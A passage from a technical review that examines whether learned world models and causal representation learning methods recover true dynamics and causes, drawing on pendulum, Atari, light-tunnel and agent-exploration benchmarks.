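| Noisy predictions, true coordinates | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
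| Noisy predictions, scrambled coordinates | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy encoder, exact predictions | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

The probes did not detect the noisy predictions because they test only the codes. The linear probe also gave a false positive when the coordinates were scrambled but nothing was wrong. LRC detected all three faults but could not distinguish a bad encoder from a bad rule. If the encoder is noisy, a small error in the starting code grows over the rollout even when the rule is exact. A model with a correct rule can therefore show the same pattern as TD-MPC2, with high reward and low LRC.

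The decoding test is meant to detect when a variable is missing from the codes, and none of these faults removed one. The reasons for using that test are the argument about collapse and a later example from the same group's work.

### The memoriser

A model could also produce good rollouts by replaying stored experience. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a scale that has the true simulator at the top and the best of several crude substitutes at the bottom. The main substitute is a memoriser, which finds the stored observation nearest to the current one, outputs the observation that followed it, and repeats the search from there. The others are a memoriser that searches an autoencoder's codes, an untrained network, and a forecast that nothing moves.

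The pendulum experiment used 35 TD-MPC2 models, five for each of seven settings, with the state passed through a fixed random network. A score of 1 means that the predicted path matches the true one, and 0 means that it is no more accurate than predicting no motion. With standard settings, the models scored 0.60 against the memoriser's 0.47 over five steps, and 0.58 against 0.28 over ten. Over 25 steps they scored −0.01, about the same as predicting no motion. After correction for multiple tests, the models beat the memoriser in two of the seven settings at five steps, six at ten and none at 25.

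The network beat the memoriser at ten steps, so nearest-neighbour lookup in the stored data can't explain its forecasts, but they could still come from smooth interpolation between examples or from a wrong law that happens to fit. Francisco and colleagues also scored simulators with deliberately wrong values for gravity, damping and motor strength, and those with the largest errors scored about 0.59, the same as the network. The score can also miss timing errors, because it measures the distance between two paths when each can be followed at its own pace.

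The comparison may also have favoured the network. The memoriser could search only a quarter of the replay buffer, the store of experience TD-MPC2 learns from, and the test windows came from the other three quarters. The network may therefore have trained on the windows it was tested on. A memoriser with access to those windows would have scored much higher.

Francisco and colleagues then changed the network's latent state and compared the change in its forecast with the simulator's response to the corresponding change. A model that predicted no response would have an error of 1. The average errors were between 0.84 and 1.05 at five steps, and above 1 in every setting at ten and 25 steps. They used a linear map to translate latent states into observations, so a model with a nonlinear encoding would look worse than it is. Still, beating a memoriser on ordinary rollouts didn't guarantee a sensible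 response to a change in the latent state.

### Atari games

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports more encouraging results for IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that predict the next frames of Atari games. In Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND, and probes for its vertical position scored just under 0.6 on both. In Pong, probes for the ball's position scored 0.95 or better. Probes on Breakout's raw pixels did worse at locating the ball than guessing the mean, so the models had made its position easier to read. In IRIS, most of this improvement comes from the part that compresses each image, whose output already gave 0.83 for horizontal position before reaching the predictive part. Probes on the models also read the paddle and the score almost perfectly, but so did probes on raw pixels.

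A probe can read a variable from a model's activations even if that variable doesn't affect the output, so Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. The directions therefore influence the predictions, but Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the right place. A large shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more than a small one, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

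The Atari probes covered positions and scores but not speeds, so their results are compatible with those for pendulums and carts, where positions were also fairly easy to read.

### A different training recipe

The group that proposed the faithfulness test has also built a model that does much better on it. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, made two main changes. Their network predicts how fast the code is changing and adds a small step in that direction:

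ẑ(t + Δt) = ẑ(t) + Δt · f̂(ẑ(t), a(t))

They also train it on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of one. As in PokeWorld, tracking speed helps a network more when it has to predict further ahead. In one version of world2vec, lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 20 raised LRC after one second from 59% to 90% on the pendulum and from 0% to 86% on CartPole.

In the main comparison, world2vec learned from images and scored 96 to 98% after one second, averaged over the three tasks. One-step networks of similar size scored 37 to 51%. The better of world2vec's two versions, trained without rewards, earned 826 out of 1,000 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher. On CartPole, despite an LRC of 98%, it earned only 232, compared with 894 for TD-MPC2.

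In the tests of training length, the other version scored 89% for LRC on CartPole, but in the decoding test a nonlinear probe explained only 39% of the variance in the true state. Like the speed-only encoder's codes, its codes were easy to predict partly because they left out so much of the state.

LRC also depends heavily on the test episodes, because they sample only some of the states and actions that the definition of faithfulness covers. Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on their own Reacher data, and it scored 95% on new episodes of random actions but reached only 15% of its goals. Another copy, trained on LeWM's original data, scored 0 on those episodes but reached 82% of its goals. A planner takes actions that rarely occur at random, so a good score on random episodes doesn't show that the model is right in the states the planner will reach.

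### Seventy-one attractors

Schmidt and colleagues also applied world2vec to 71 chaotic systems, scrambling each system's state variables into 50 observed numbers. Here one version of the model fitted an equation made of products of its latent variables. They varied the random noise in the systems' motion and measured how much of the true state a linear function of the latent variables could recover.

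Without noise, the median R-squared was about 0.7 for the equation-based model and 0.8 for one with an ordinary network as its rule. At the highest noise level, these rose to 0.97 and 0.98. A baseline that assumed the state never changes reached 0.8 at that level, so the noise itself accounts for much of the gain. Noise helps because it moves the state in every direction, which reveals how all the variables differ. The guarantee Klindt and colleagues proved for LeJEPA also assumes random noise in the dynamics. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives conditions under which a model that receives the actions recovers each variable separately. Its practical version also assumes additive Gaussian noise, although the method tolerated moderate violations in experiments.

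This is good evidence that accurate recovery is possible under favourable conditions. The observations included the full state, so the model didn't have to infer velocities, and there were no actions. Schmidt and colleagues also gave the equation-based model the highest degree of the true equations, which removes one source of misspecification. They show a recovered equation for one system, which they chose from the ten with the best rollouts because its three training runs agreed most closely. They don't report how many of the 71 equations were right.

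### Is a pendulum an easier test?

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider argue that a model which fails on systems this simple is unlikely to learn accurate dynamics in more complex ones. They also describe their results as counterexamples, which is the safer reading. One agent that controls a cart well with a poor model is enough to refute the idea that good control implies an accurate model. The argument about complex systems also requires simple systems to be easier in every respect that matters for learning, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

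Maes and colleagues found that LeWM did worse than its rivals on the simplest of four tasks, moving a dot between two rooms, but beat them on two harder ones. They suspect its training method, which spreads the codes over a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, works badly when the data vary in only a few. Noise-free pendulums may cause a similar problem, and the attractor experiments suggest that messier motion can make the state easier to recover.

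The ranking of models can also reverse from one system to another. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on true states and compared their errors over 90 predicted steps. A model that predicts rates of change, as world2vec does, had an error of about 0.0000001 on a rotating body, compared with 0.08 for the dynamics component of DreamerV3. On the Atari game Pong, the same model had the largest error of the four, 2,684, compared with 1,095 for DreamerV3's component and 333 for the best model. Li and colleagues suggest that predicting rates of change suits smooth physical motion but not abrupt changes, so world2vec's success on pendulums may not carry over to systems that change abruptly.

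The difficulty with velocity seems to carry over to at least one harder task. On a simulated 3D robot arm, predictions from nonlinear probes of LeWM's codes had a correlation of 0.999 with a block's position but only 0.39 with the arm's joint speeds. Codes from a much larger pretrained image encoder gave 0.85 for the speeds. But both encoders process one frame at a time, and a still image doesn't show motion, so the higher figure probably reflects a link between the arm's pose and its usual speed in the training data. That link would mislead a planner that moved the arm in an unusual way.

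## A light tunnel with known causes: do recovery methods work on real measurements?

Researchers trained most of the networks described so far to predict, then checked whether the networks had also found the true variables. Causal representation learning methods are designed to find them. They try to recover the hidden variables, and the causal links between them, from raw observations such as images. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot single out the true variables, so each method relies on extra information, such as records of the same system under different interventions. A method usually comes with a proof that, given unlimited data, the best solution to its training problem is the true one, apart from harmless relabelling or rescaling.

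These proofs need strong assumptions. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists six that the closest earlier results rely on together. Each intervention must change exactly one hidden variable and cut its links to its usual causes. Interventions must come in pairs that differ enough from each other, the samples must be independent, and the researcher must know how many hidden variables there are. Researchers usually test a new method on data they generated to meet its assumptions. The theorem already guarantees success on such data, so a good score mainly shows that the code works and that a finite amount of data can be enough. It provides little evidence about whether real cameras and machines meet the assumptions, or how badly the method fails if they only nearly do.

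### Five inputs and a camera

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests three such methods on a real optical experiment. The light tunnel is a long chamber with a light source at one end and a camera facing it through two rotating polarisers (filters that pass light vibrating in one direction). The experimenters set five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs and the angles of the two polarisers. The methods must recover these inputs from the camera images and, in some cases, additional readings from light, current and angle sensors.

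The polarisers scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles and β₀ is a positive constant, because even crossed polarisers let some light through. This dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so turning both polarisers by ten degrees leaves it unchanged. To find each angle separately, a method has to use reflections from the polarisers' frames, which form a halo around the edge of the image.

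Gamella and colleagues checked that the images contain enough information to recover the true inputs. They trained a small network on 5,000 images labeled with those inputs, and it predicted the inputs behind new images with an R-squared of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another.

The inputs affect the measurements through a real physical process with real noise. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add errors. The causal links among the inputs are synthetic, because a computer program chose the settings and, for example, made the green level follow the red one. The tunnel can therefore test a method's assumptions about how causes produce measurements, but not its assumptions about how causes influence one another. The program chose settings that satisfied each method's assumptions about those influences, so a violation of them can't explain a failure.

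### From 0.891 to 0.285

Contrastive causal representation learning, which Buchholz and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares images taken under different interventions. It assumes that each hidden variable is a linear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and it needs an intervention on every variable. Gamella and colleagues collected 10,000 images without intervention and 10,000 under each of five interventions, each shifting the average of one input.

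They paired each learned variable with a different true one, choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation (ignoring sign), called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They also counted errors in the learned causal graph. A misplaced link counts as two errors, since one link is missing and another shouldn't be there.

For comparison, they ran the same method on a synthetic ablation, in which a simulator replaces the tunnel. The simulator takes the same inputs but generates the images with a small neural network trained on other tunnel data, and identical settings always give an identical image. The method scored 0.891 on the simulated images and 0.285 on the real ones. Graph errors rose from 2.0 on the simulated images to 7.6 on the real ones, where the five runs gave very different graphs.

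A method can reach an MCC of 0.891 while still mixing the true variables. If two true variables are independent with equal variance, and a method learns z₁ + 0.5z₂ and 0.5z₁ + z₂, each learned variable has a correlation of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, with the true variable it matches, although it also includes the other at half the weight. If the true variables had a correlation of 0.9, the same mixtures would score 0.99. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that when the true variables are correlated, the MCC can reach 0.97 for a representation that still mixes them. The tunnel's inputs were correlated because the program linked them, so the score on simulated images may be too high, but this doubt does not apply to the low score on real images.

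Gamella and colleagues think that noise explains the drop. Buchholz's theory can handle noise that is added to the measurements, but the code assumes there is none. In the tunnel, the ratio of noise to signal depends on the polariser angles. The method has to detect interventions from shifts in its learned variables, and the researchers suggest that noise leaves it too little statistical power to do so.

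Noise is a plausible explanation, but the simulator, a small network that imitates a camera, probably also smooths away some of the fine detail in the images. Averaging many real photographs taken at the same settings would remove most of the noise but keep the real optics, which would show whether the noise or the lost detail matters. In early tests, the method also failed whenever the random terms in the inputs had a non-zero average, even though moving a variable's zero point doesn't change what causes it.

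### Failures on the simulator too

The multiview method (Yao et al., 2024) learns what several kinds of measurement have in common. In the tunnel, the image depends on all five inputs, a group of light and current readings depends only on the colours, and each angle sensor depends on one angle. Comparing the image with these readings should recover the colours, and comparing it with an angle sensor should recover that angle. Gamella and colleagues helped the method somewhat by specifying which of its learned variables to treat as shared.

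The method did about equally well on real and simulated data. It recovered the colours but not the angles, which is the opposite of what its theory would suggest. Different colour settings can produce similar light readings, which violates one of the theory's assumptions, whereas an angle sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle itself. The method learned to copy the angle from the sensor, but its image encoder failed to find the same angle in the picture. After seeing the results, Gamella and colleagues guessed that colours are easier because the image already stores red, green and blue in separate channels.

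CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from sequences in which the hidden variables change over time. Gamella and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps, intervened on one randomly chosen input in 70% of them, and gave CITRIS labels identifying which input it was. CITRIS sorts its learned variables into groups, one for each input. Ideally, each group predicts its own input with an R-squared of 1 and every other input with an R-squared of 0. The average R-squared for a group's own input was only 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data, while the highest for an input predicted from the wrong group was 0.620 on real data and 0.636 on simulated data. The test inputs were independent of one another, so correlations between them can't explain these high scores. CITRIS had learned information about at least some inputs but encoded it in the wrong groups.

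The original CITRIS experiments used the true hidden values to decide which trained version to keep. Gamella and colleagues skipped this step because those values aren't available in real applications, and they saw no sign that skipping it hurt the final score. They also tried doubling the training time and fixing the assignment of groups to inputs, but neither helped.

### How much does a failure show?

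The synthetic ablation helps locate the cause of a failure. If a method works on the simulator but fails on the tunnel, as the contrastive method did, it depends on an assumption that the real measurements violate. If it fails on both, real noise can't be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the multiview method and CITRIS failed because of a mix of violated assumptions and training problems, but they can't rule out an unsuitable architecture or too little data.

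In another check on the multiview method, they trained its image encoder on the same data with the true angles as labels. It recovered the angles with an R-squared of 0.993, so the encoder can represent the right answer. Either the multiview objective doesn't favour that answer on this data, or training fails to find it. One could test which by starting the multiview training from the encoder trained on the labels. If the encoder then stopped recovering the angles, the objective would be the problem. If it still recovered them, the original training probably just failed to find the answer.

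Gamella and colleagues stress that "only a negative result is truly informative". The tunnel has five causes, a fixed camera and simple optics, so a general method that fails there will probably fail in more complicated settings, while one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. Their evidence is strongest against the methods in the form available to practitioners. They reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, searched widely over training settings and got help from the researchers who developed two of the methods. But they chose methods partly by whether code was available, and a method can fail because of a poor implementation even if the theorem behind it is correct.

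Gamella and colleagues have also softened their summary. In the abstract for their talk at the 2025 ICML conference, they wrote that all three methods "fail to recover" the causes. In the current version, they write that the methods fail to consistently recover them, which better fits the multiview method's success with colours. They made their corrections after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and others. The main corrections concern how they describe the multiview scores and whether different inputs always produce different images.

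### Has any later method passed?

No later published method seems to recover the five inputs from the tunnel's images. The tunnel's causal structure is much easier to recover when a method receives the variables directly. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) used 40,000 measurements from the tunnel, each with the three colour settings and seven sensor readings. The data were labelled to show which measurements came from the same condition and which condition had no intervention, but not which colour had been changed in the others. The paper's method found the correct direction of all 23 causal links, so most of the difficulty in the image test seems to be finding the variables in the pixels. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the sensor data that accompany the images in the same benchmark, but only to predict a light reading from known colour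 settings.

Other recent work still tests recovery mainly in simulation. The method in *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reached an MCC of about 0.95 on synthetic data, but the paper uses real data only to test forecasts. *ROPES* (2025) recovers robot poses from simulated images. The benchmark *CausalVerse* (2025) has far more realistic images than most, but its images also have to be simulated so that the true causes are known.

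Results on CausalVerse show how much the choice of score matters. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), one network trained to tell matching images from non-matching ones had an R-squared of 0.92 for the true variables but an MCC of only 0.36. It kept nearly all the information about the variables but mixed them together, like the network in the earlier example that stored the sum and difference of a cup's and a knife's positions.

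Acartürk and colleagues respond to the gap between theory and practice by proving a weaker guarantee, which covers recovery of a block of variables as a group but not separation of the variables inside it. In the tunnel, a block might be the two polariser angles. The theorem no longer needs interventions on single variables, but it does require that nothing outside the block causes anything inside it, and that the interventions together affect the block in enough different ways. In experiments with a simulated robot, the method kept a good deal of information about the block even when the data broke further assumptions. A planner that has to turn only one polariser would still need the two angles separated.

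### Better fit with the wrong structure

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) shows that weakening a method's assumptions can improve its fit to the data but worsen its recovery of the causes. In the paper's synthetic test, three hidden binary variables produce nine measurements. The data come from 12 environments with 500 observations each. Three environments have no intervention. In each of the other nine, one intervention changes how one hidden variable depends on its causes.

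Their method is Bayesian and uses no information about where the interventions happened. Its prior sets the expected share of possible interventions that occur at a tenth, and rules out any that would change a variable's distribution too little to detect. In one version, Garg and colleagues removed this minimum size, and in another they let every rule change in every environment. The table gives averages over ten datasets. Intervention error is the share of possible interventions that the method got wrong. Measurement error is the average error in the estimated effects of the hidden variables on the measurements. Fit is the average log probability of an observation, in nats.

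| Version | Intervention error | Measurement error | Fit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.260 | 8.45 | −13.3 |
| No minimum size | 0.547 | 10.51 | −12.0 |
| Every rule free to change | not applicable | 10.89 | −10.5 |

Anyone who chose among these versions by fit would pick the one with the largest measurement error.

The two coins from the start of the report show why it helps to assume that interventions are rare. X causes Y, which equals 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0. Suppose that X is 1 in 90% of cases in a new environment, instead of 50%. A model with the correct causal order has to change only the probability of X. A model with the order reversed has to raise the probability that Y is 1 from 0.5 to 0.74, and the probability that X is 1 when Y is 1 from 0.8 to about 0.97. Assuming few changes therefore favors the correct order. If every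 rule can change in every environment, both orders fit perfectly, and more data from such environments won't show which is correct.

The minimum size guards against a different mistake, treating sampling error as a real change. In 500 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the share of heads is typically off by about two percentage points. Garg and colleagues found that models that allowed tiny interventions often inferred extra ones that had not happened.

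This explains the loss of structure, but not why the fit improved so much. When every rule can change, the model has seven free probabilities for the eight combinations of hidden values in each environment, or 84 in total. Fitting noise with 84 parameters should improve the average score over 6,000 observations by less than 0.01 nats, but the reported gain was 2.8. Given the distributions Garg and colleagues drew their data from, the true model should score about −10.2 (roughly 8.6 nats of measurement noise plus 1.6 nats for the three hidden variables), so the true structure would have fitted about as well as the freest version did. The full method probably scored lower because its search algorithm often failed to find that structure, and the extra freedom made it easier to reach a good fit without finding it.

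The full method's recovery was modest too. Only 9 of the 36 possible interventions happened, so a method that always predicted no interventions would have an error of 0.25, slightly better than the full method's 0.260. Some of the error may come from runs that detected the interventions but assigned them to the wrong variables.

Garg and colleagues also applied the method to 85,851 responses to the World Values Survey, treating each country as an environment. It found three hidden variables, which they interpret as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, and placed them in that causal order. When they let every rule change in every country, the method found the same three variables, but their causal order became arbitrary. The order therefore depends on the assumption that few rules differ between countries, and the true order for real survey respondents isn't known, so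 the result can't be checked against it.

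## Unfamiliar worlds: can an agent answer questions about interventions?

In the light tunnel, the experimenters chose the interventions and gave the methods the results, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to choose its own interventions. In several recent test suites, an agent explores such an environment without a goal, then answers questions about how the environment works. Some suites score only the agent's behaviour, so researchers can compare a neural network, a program and a person without examining their internal workings.

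### Explore first, answer later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing protocol called WorldTest and a set of 43 small grid worlds called AutumnBench. In one world, the agent moves a probe around a dark grid to find hidden treasures, while a bar at the top gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest one. Other worlds resemble Atari games, the game of Nim or growing plants. The agent can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world. It earns no reward and has no time limit. It knows what type of question will follow, but not the question itself.

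When the agent decides that it is ready, it faces one of three challenges.

- **Masked frames.** The agent watches a sequence of frames with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** The agent acts in a copy of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to name the first frame that the old rules could not have produced. Late answers earn partial credit and early ones earn nothing, except that one step early still counts as correct.
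- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a target pattern, without resets.

Each world has three challenges, making 129 problems. Warrier and colleagues gave each problem to 20 people, from a pool of 517 participants, and to several language models, which received the grid as text. Humans scored 90.2%. In the latest version of the paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on masked frames, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning. The previous best, o3, scored 27.5%, so these figures will probably soon be out of date.

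Warrier and colleagues set the human score for each problem at the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, rather than the average, because many participants in online studies make little effort. A problem that only six of the 20 people solved therefore counts as fully solved. Each model had one attempt per problem, so a model that solved such problems 30% of the time would score 30% on them. People may still be much better than these models, but the difference is smaller than the published gap.

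A low score also doesn't prove that an agent's world model is poor, because the agent may use a good model badly. Warrier and colleagues tested a program that had the true simulator of every world, and it fell short of the human score on all three challenges. One reason is that it searched at most ten steps ahead when planning, which isn't enough for some goals.

During exploration, people reset every world at least once, and afterwards they often repeated much of what they had just done, as you would to test the effect of changing one step. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. But the models did see most of the rules in action. People triggered 92.5% of the rules in a world's program on average, and the five models in the main comparison triggered between 69% and 83%. o3 triggered 78%, a figure nearly three times its score, so much of its trouble seems to lie in what it inferred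 from its observations or how it used those inferences, and not only in what it failed to try.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can reach almost any goal in an environment must have a model of how that environment works. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the full state. It receives a goal, such as a list of states to visit in order, and for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

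The proof shows how to extract the transition probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose you want to know the probability p that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. You give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press left first, then try a in s ten times and land in s′ at most k times; or
- press right first, then try a in s ten times and land in s′ more than k times.

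The agent commits itself with its first press, so the press reveals which outcome is likelier. If p is 0.3, "at most two" has a 38% chance and "at most three" has a 65% chance. A perfect agent therefore presses right when k is two and left when k is three, which puts p at roughly 0.3. Longer goals give a finer estimate. Richens and colleagues bound the error by

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

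With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,000 steps.

They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

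The bound allows large relative errors for rare events. For an event with probability p = 0.001, the bound with 100-step goals is about 0.005, so an agent could satisfy it while treating the event as impossible or as five times likelier than it is. Errors of this size are serious if the event is an accident.

The theorem also requires many goals of the right kind. An agent that only has to reach a state on its next step must know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even rough probabilities from such an agent. The theorem is therefore consistent with the agents that balanced a pole using a poor model, since each of them had only one task. It is also hard to check that an agent meets the theorem's standard, which compares the agent's success rate with the best possible rate. In a new environment,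 you would normally need a good model to know what that best rate is.

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when part of the state is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended their proof to this case, and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The extension is limited because the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent must be good at bringing about events that it may be unable to see. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Most training signals for real agents refer only to observations.

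The theorem also does not cover the direction of causation between variables that change in the same time step, because an agent can plan perfectly from their joint probabilities alone.

### A crystal laboratory

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can find that direction. Each episode takes place in a simulated laboratory with a newly drawn causal graph of three to seven variables. One variable is the frequency of a crystal, and the others are properties such as temperature and conductivity. In most episodes, each variable is a constant plus a weighted sum of its causes. The agent reads a few earlier measurements and adjusts the properties of one crystal. It then has to work out the frequency of a second crystal from its other properties, which the agent can see. Both crystals obey the same equations. At every step, the agent also writes down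 the causal links it believes exist and an equation for frequency.

An intervention here changes the constant in a variable's equation but leaves the variable connected to its causes. If B = 10 + 2A and A is 5, then B is 20, and changing the constant from 10 to 30 makes B 40. This still reveals the direction of causation, because only B and the variables downstream of it change.

Yang and colleagues score the stated graph by F1, which is 1 if the agent lists all the true links and no others, and falls with each missing or wrong link.

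| Agent, number of variables | Evidence | Correct frequency | F1, all links | F1, links into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high, 6 | 20 measurements | 92% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2-high, 6 | 5 measurements, up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5-mini, 4 | 2 measurements, own interventions | 48% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-mini, 4 | Ready-made interventions | 90% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
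| GPT-5-mini, 6 | 2 measurements, own interventions | 24% | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5-mini, 6 | Ready-made interventions | 44% | 0.57 | 0.72 |

In each pair of rows, the version that predicts better has the worse graph. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct prediction is not enough evidence that an agent has found the mechanism.

The first pair supports this only in a limited sense. With measurements alone, every link GPT-5.2-high stated was correct, but it stated only about a third of the true links, those leading to frequency. It had the right equation for frequency but left out how the other properties affect one another. The question didn't require those other links, because in the standard version frequency is never a cause and the second crystal's other properties are all visible. An agent can therefore predict frequency by ordinary regression, without answering any question about interventions.

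The ready-made interventions are better evidence. Yang and colleagues chose them to narrow down the possible graphs, and GPT-5-mini predicted far better with them, but its graph got slightly worse. With four variables, even the links into frequency were less accurate. A wrong equation can still predict correctly when one property is a fixed function of another. If B always equals 2A, an equation containing 6A predicts as well as one containing 3B until somebody changes B without changing A.

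The written graph may also understate what an agent has learned. When GPT-5.2-high had only interventions and no earlier measurements, it predicted frequency correctly in nearly every four-variable episode, but its F1 for the links into frequency was at most about 0.33. It could hardly have made those predictions without learning what determines frequency, so its written hypothesis was probably empty or out of date in many runs.

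### How many graphs are left?

Yang and colleagues also count how many causal graphs remain compatible with the interventions an agent has made, a number they call the IMEC (from "interventional Markov equivalence class"). This number depends on which variables the agent adjusts as well as on how many experiments it runs. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C. In passive data, A and C are related only through B, which leaves three possible graphs: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. If the agent adjusts C, neither A nor B changes, so B must cause C. But A could still be either the cause or the effect of B, so two graphs remain. If the agent adjusts A instead, B and C both change, which leaves only the true graph.

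GPT-5.2-high ended an episode with an average of 1.48 possible graphs remaining when there were three variables and 3.62 when there were four. GPT-5-mini ended with 1.92 and 4.54. Some of this ambiguity may be unavoidable, because agents can adjust only some of the properties.

The count also seems to leave out information that the agents used. GPT-5.2-high stated the correct graph in every three-variable episode, and its average F1 with four variables was 0.96. If it had been guessing among three or four graphs, it would have done much worse. For instance, it could infer a lot about the links from the exact size of each response when the equations had no noise. An IMEC above 1 shows that the pattern of interventions did not determine the graph, but the agent may still have worked it out from other information.

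The agents stopped early. GPT-5-mini left about half of its interventions unused in episodes with four and five variables. It did so equally in successful and failed runs, so stopping early doesn't by itself explain the failures. Unlike successful runs, failed runs usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own measurements. Telling the agent to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its success rate with four variables from 48% to 60%. That is only six more episodes out of 50, which could be chance, but the check takes almost no extra effort.

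### Replaying an episode with one change

A counterfactual test suite gets its correct answers by replaying a simulation with one thing changed and the hidden values and noise kept the same. Reusing the random seed does not always keep the noise the same. If the change causes an extra collision and the simulator draws a random number for it, every later event gets a different draw. Storing the noise for each object and time step is safer.

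*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) is an early suite of this kind, with about 300,000 simulated experiments involving falling block towers, bouncing balls and collisions. The objects' masses and friction are invisible, and in the towers the direction of gravity also varies. A model receives six seconds of video and a copy of the opening frame with one object moved or removed, and has to predict where everything ends up. Baradel and colleagues made sure that for every scene at least two settings of the hidden values led to clearly different outcomes, so a model cannot do well from the altered frame alone. It has to use the video to estimate, say, which block is heavy.

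Newer suites also check that a change has no effects where it shouldn't. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot's grasp, whose direction should affect how the object moves afterwards but not the object's mass or the lighting. *CRONOS* (2026) renders the same physical event from a different viewpoint or with a different surface appearance, neither of which should alter the predicted motion. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) runs a video model twice from the same moment with the same stored noise but different actions. Any difference between the two videos must begin at that moment and stay within the part of the scene the actions could have affected.

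*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies a setting where the hidden influence is different each time, such as a boat pushed by an unseen current. After the boat takes one heading, the model must predict where it would have ended up on another heading in the same current. An ordinary world model predicts the average outcome over all possible currents. As with the xor coins, no amount of ordinary training data can determine the outcome in an individual case, and the paper proves that a larger model doesn't help either.

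The solution is to add an assumption. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, then over a short time their effects nearly add up. The counterfactual outcome is then approximately

observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will move 10 metres east on its actual heading and 4 metres east on the alternative. If the boat actually moved 13 metres, the current added 3, so the boat would have moved 7 metres on the alternative heading. The formula fails if the disturbance multiplies the action's effect rather than adding to it. For example, suppose motors deliver the full command on average, but a worn motor delivers only half. A command of 2 then produces 1. For a command of 4, the formula gives 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, but the correct answer is 2.

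On four simulators with image input, the correction raised the R-squared for counterfactual outcomes from 0.38–0.46 to 0.86–0.96 without retraining the models. The corrected models also outperformed a predictor that had the true simulator but didn't know which disturbance had occurred. When the task was to identify the action that would have reached the goal, they succeeded in 35 to 69% of cases, compared with 14 to 23% for a planner with the true simulator. Only the corrected models received the observed outcome, so neither comparison shows that the learned models were better than the simulator.

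These are good answers to counterfactual questions but weak evidence about the structure the networks learned, because the same networks scored below 0.5 without the correction. The improvement came from the observed outcome and an assumption the researchers supplied. As the theory predicts, the method failed when objects made sudden contact or when the disturbance scaled the command.

### Other ways to pass

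An agent can also pass a test of interventions because it was trained on similar ones. Baradel and colleagues trained their network on pairs of videos that included the true outcome of each change. They tested it on new scenes, but with the same kinds of change, moving or removing an object. Success shows that the network can estimate hidden values and use them to predict the effects of a familiar kind of change, but this ability may not extend to an unfamiliar one, such as tilting the floor.

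A stricter test would withhold one intervention during exploration and then ask about its effect. In the chain A → B → C, an agent that has adjusted only A can work out that adjusting B would change C but not A, whereas an agent that only remembers what followed each of its actions has no record of adjusting B to draw on. CausaLab could run this test with few changes, by blocking the control for one property during exploration and later asking what that control does.

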